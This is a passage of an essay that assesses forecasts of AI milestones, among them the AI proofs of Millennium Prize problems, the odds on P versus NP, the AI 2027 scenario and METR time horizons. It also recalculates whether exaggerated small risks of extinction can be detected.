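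A disproof of Navier–Stokes counts as much as a proof, so OpenAI's answer is eligible in that respect. But the two-year wait starts only when a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, publishes the solution. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the wait would last until September 2028. The institute can relax its conditions on what counts as an outlet if experts advise it that a solution is probably correct, but that wouldn't shorten the wait.

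The Clay Mathematics Institute could also change the rules, which it alone has the authority to do, but it doesn't seem inclined to. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but maintains that "the unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable". So the 2027 question will very probably resolve "no", although AI has solved two of the problems.

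The answer to the 2030 question is much less certain. A journal still has until the end of 2028 to publish one of the proofs, but the institute may not reach a decision by the end of 2030. The institute says that acceptance should follow from human understanding, which may take a long time for a proof of 17 million lines. Navier–Stokes has the better chance because mathematicians have had a written version since September.

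If the 2027 question resolves "no", Mayland's forecast of 2% will get a Brier score of 0.0004, and the median expert's 10% will get 0.01. A panelist who predicted the mathematics perfectly but forgot the two-year rule and answered 90% will get 0.81. A lower score on this question therefore doesn't indicate a better understanding of AI, because the score mostly depends on whether people read the institute's rules.

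A reader also cannot infer from an expert's answer what that expert believes about AI. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 60% chance of an AI proof in time for 2030, but only a one-in-three chance that the institute would approve it by the deadline. That expert should answer 20%. Another expert, who never looked up the rules and thinks there is only a 20% chance of a proof, will give the same answer. The median does not show that the two disagree strongly about AI.

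The experts' 10% for 2027 is a sign of this confusion. To qualify, a solution would have had to appear within about four months of their answers. Some of them pointed out that this made success almost impossible, so much of the 10% probably came from people who were thinking about a proof rather than a prize. The 10% was too high as a forecast of what FRI asked, but too low as a forecast of when AI would find a proof.

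Strict criteria are still useful. Without them, people could be arguing about whether OpenAI's result counts, particularly because Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician, has asked whether his and Alpöge's work on closely related problems helped train OpenAI's models. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its public release, but admits that anonymised records of how the two mathematicians used its products may have been used to improve its models. An institution with written rules is a sensible judge of such questions, but anyone who quotes the resulting probability should quote the rules too.

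### Dates for the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem (user isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). On related questions, forecasters expected the next solution, by humans or AI, in September 2031, a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059 and one to P versus NP in September 2072, though only 21 people had forecast the last two.

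Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which didn't require AI to solve the problem, had closed at 58%. That is hard to reconcile with a median date of 2031, but different people answered the two questions, possibly at different times, so the forecasts need not be as consistent as a single forecaster's should be.

In the months before the proofs, some of these forecasts hardly changed. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and get the result into a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast moved from June 2035 in November 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's proof. With about twenty forecasters, a shift of that size means little, but they evidently hadn't seen a reason to move the date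 earlier.

The forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved earlier, but not by enough. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows it still in the 2040s in July 2026 and at 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that this is slightly unfair, because many people on the forecasting site don't update their numbers, so its active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, did no better, having suggested 2050 a month before Alpöge's announcement, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026).

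A median date can't be scored directly, because it doesn't give the probability for any particular year. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that the chance of a proof is the same every year. A median nine years away then implies about a 7% chance in the first year, and the 2059 median implies about 2%. One event that was given a 7% chance shouldn't discredit a forecaster. An event given 2% is more troubling, especially alongside the Olympiad result, which superforecasters had also put at about 2%.

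Commentators may be picking out failed forecasts after the fact and forgetting dozens of famous problems that nobody has solved. This worry is reasonable in general but weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named it in advance as the problem whose solution would show that AI had become extremely capable.

Some people did better. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before the news whether an AI proof was still several years off. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. One of his blog's readers had bet another a penny that someone would settle it by the end of 2027. The bettor was right, but thousands of people make predictions online, and at least one of them is usually right.

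### A language model's 0.05%

The most confident forecast that turned out wrong came from a Claude model. It gave a 0.05% probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, and described any estimate above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated".

The model's answer was close to what history suggests for human mathematicians. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half of those still open are resolved every 100 years. At that rate, a given conjecture has a 0.08% chance of being resolved in a particular 40 days. Even the slow-moving Metaculus median of 2035, assuming a constant yearly chance, gives about 0.8% for 40 days, which is 16 times the model's answer.

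The model's figure is therefore what a forecaster would get by considering only the reference class "famous conjectures". That would have been excellent practice in most decades, but in November 2026 it left out the most important evidence, which was that AI systems had been solving famous problems for months.

In the model's later assessment, its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask about a proof in a particular 40-day period if they have heard a rumour of one. If such a question is 20 times as likely when a proof exists as when it doesn't, a probability of 0.05% should rise to about 1%, which is still low but twice the level the model had rated badly miscalibrated. Organised tournaments mostly avoid this problem because organisers write the questions before anyone could know the answer.

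### The jump in the odds on P versus NP

After the Riemann hypothesis was proved, attention moved to P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answer a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Within about a week, traders on a real-money market raised the probability that it would be resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%.

Moving from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, which isn't absurd. The news would justify the move if an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 were 19 times as likely in futures where AI settles P versus NP by the end of 2027 as in futures where it doesn't. But AI had been producing major results in mathematics since the summer, and a trader who followed them should already have put the probability above 5%. Mowshowitz agrees, and also calls the jump an overreaction. If the right price beforehand was 15%, moving to 50% would take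 a ratio of only 5.7.

The prices for different deadlines are also hard to reconcile. The market gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution in the 37 days that remained of 2026. If the chance stayed the same for every later 37-day period, the total before 2028 would be about 85%, but the market put it at a little over 50%. The prices therefore imply that the chance of a resolution is high for five weeks and then drops sharply, which is strange given that AI is improving. This would make sense if traders suspected that some company already had a proof and was about to announce it. Mowshowitz instead thinks that 16% was too high and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

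Smaller markets have a problem like LEAP's. One of them, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, stood in February 2026 at 75% for no proof, 20% for a collaboration between people and AI, and 3% for AI alone. A proof counts only if a prestigious journal publishes it after peer review. Referees might not finish checking a proof in time, in which case the 75% would score well despite being a bad forecast of the mathematics.

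### A scenario that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts were too slow, but the scenario *AI 2027*, which gives month-by-month predictions, was too fast. In August 2026, sixteen months after publication, its authors graded their own predictions and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At that pace, events were about two to five months behind the scenario.

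This is an impressive result for a detailed story about a fast-moving subject, but the errors were consistently in one direction. The part about early 2026, which centred on the automation of coding, matched events well. The part about mid-2026 was less accurate. The scenario expected China to merge its AI projects into one effort, which had not happened, and it described the leading companies' security against criminal gangs and insiders as stronger than it was. The authors think their largest error was their forecast of how much the public would care about AI.

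The forecasters graded their own predictions, which is a reason for some caution. They dropped predictions that were out of date, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. Progress on one measure, how much AI speeds up software research, looks especially slow partly because they have since lowered their estimate of where it stood when the scenario begins. They explain these choices, so a sceptic can redo the comparison using different choices.

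The August grading expressed actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. It can show that progress was slower than in the scenario, but not whether the forecasters had been overconfident. Scoring their probabilities would require knowing the chance they gave to progress at least as slow as what occurred. By November the same forecasters were moving their dates earlier again, because progress at Anthropic had been faster than their model predicted.

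### Time horizons

LEAP panelists have also forecast METR's time horizons, in this case for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts:

| | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Even chance of an 8-hour horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
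| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its results. The model's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes was already above the public's forecast for December and within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

The 2026 question won't be resolved until the end of the year, and one strong model isn't enough to establish a trend. But the experts' two answers are hard to reconcile, whatever METR reports. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, while reaching 8 hours by the end of 2030 would then mean doubling only about every three years. If the seven-month pace continued from the May measurement, AI would pass 8 hours in early 2027.

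There may be good reasons for expecting a sudden slowdown. Measuring long tasks is difficult, and some panelists may have doubted that METR would publish a figure above 8 hours soon after AI could reach it. The medians may also come from different people. Even so, many experts seem to have extended a trend when forecasting for December and relied on a general sense that things take a while when forecasting for a more distant date. The superforecasters' answers also imply a sudden slowdown, but a much smaller one.

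Murphy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders did when they warned of imminent superintelligence. So far, the panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, and probably in time horizons too. This is some evidence for the leaders' general view of progress, but none of these questions measures superintelligence.

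### Whether anyone can detect exaggerated small risks

All these forecasts concern events that could happen within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim about rare events. They argue that if a forecaster systematically overestimates very small risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable", so nobody could find out that the forecaster's 1% estimate for extinction should be one in a million.

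Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except that G says 1% for anything less likely than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score. They estimate about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

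The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer *different* questions. Most of the difference in their scores then comes from luck on ordinary events, such as whether F got more surprises among the 50% questions, and this luck far outweighs the effect of G's small error. Narayanan and Kapoor are right under that assumption, and including the constants they leave out would raise the figure for the logarithmic score to about two billion.

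Tournaments, however, normally give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%, so luck on those events doesn't affect the difference between their total scores. Their scores can differ only on the remaining 1% of questions.

The calculation for the logarithmic score is short. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and *p* for the true probability of an event below the floor. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − *p* on G. If it happens, F loses ln(ε/*p*), because F had called it even less likely. Averaged over all questions, including those where the two agree,

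F's average lead per question ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

variance of the lead per question ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected total lead has to be 1.645 times its standard deviation, if the total follows a bell curve. This requires

*N* = 1.645² × variance / (average lead)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000 questions

If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, none of the questions are wasted, and the number falls by a factor of 100:

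*N* = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080 questions

The same method works for the Brier score, with 3 in place of 4:

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The bell curve is a rough approximation here because the average probability in the last row is 0.5%, so only about five of the 1,080 events would happen, and the result depends largely on those five. If the number of events is treated as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare events, F has a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,080 questions. Reaching 95% takes about 1,400 questions, or 140,000 when the probabilities range from 0 to 100%.

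These figures also assume that F is perfect, that the events are independent, and that the true probabilities below 1% are evenly spread. A real forecaster's other mistakes would add noise and raise the figures. But if most of the true probabilities were far below 1%, G's error would be larger and easier to catch. Suppose G gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If G were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

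Organisers could, with effort, ask about hundreds or thousands of rare events, such as whether each of a thousand banks will fail this quarter or whether each of a thousand dams will burst. They would have to watch for events that share a cause, since a financial crisis brings down many banks at once. Exaggerated small risks can therefore be detected, but this becomes impractical as the risks get smaller. Ruling out a stated probability of 1% takes about 300 possible events, none of which happens. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million.

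### What remains of their point for extinction

Such a test would identify people with G's habit of saying 1% because it is the smallest number that feels natural. Someone who says 1% about every dam and bank will probably do the same for extinction, so a reader could discount their estimate. In FRI's survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million after a change of format, which suggests that the habit is common.

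But a forecaster can pass the test and still be wrong about AI. Knowing how often dams burst doesn't help anyone judge whether a superintelligent system would seize power. The recalculation doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's separate point that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

Questions about rare events involving AI, such as whether a particular model will disable a hospital's computers this year, would make a more relevant test. Few exist so far, and their outcomes would often depend on one another. A single unexpected advance in AI, or a flaw that many models share, could make dozens of the events happen together, as happened on a small scale with the XPT's four AI tests. A thousand such questions might provide no more evidence than fifty independent ones.

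The milestone forecasts also can't show whether forecasters exaggerate the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. On the resolved questions about unlikely AI results, from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters mostly gave probabilities that were too low. But the risk of extinction depends on whether people keep control of capable AI as well as on how soon it arrives, so forecasters who greatly underestimated progress in mathematics could still greatly overestimate that risk.

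It would take a lot of evidence to score the XPT's two medians for extinction by AI, 3% and 0.38%, against each other. If 0.38% were right, humanity would have to survive about 110 independent opportunities for AI to wipe it out before the evidence favoured that figure over 3% by a factor of 20.
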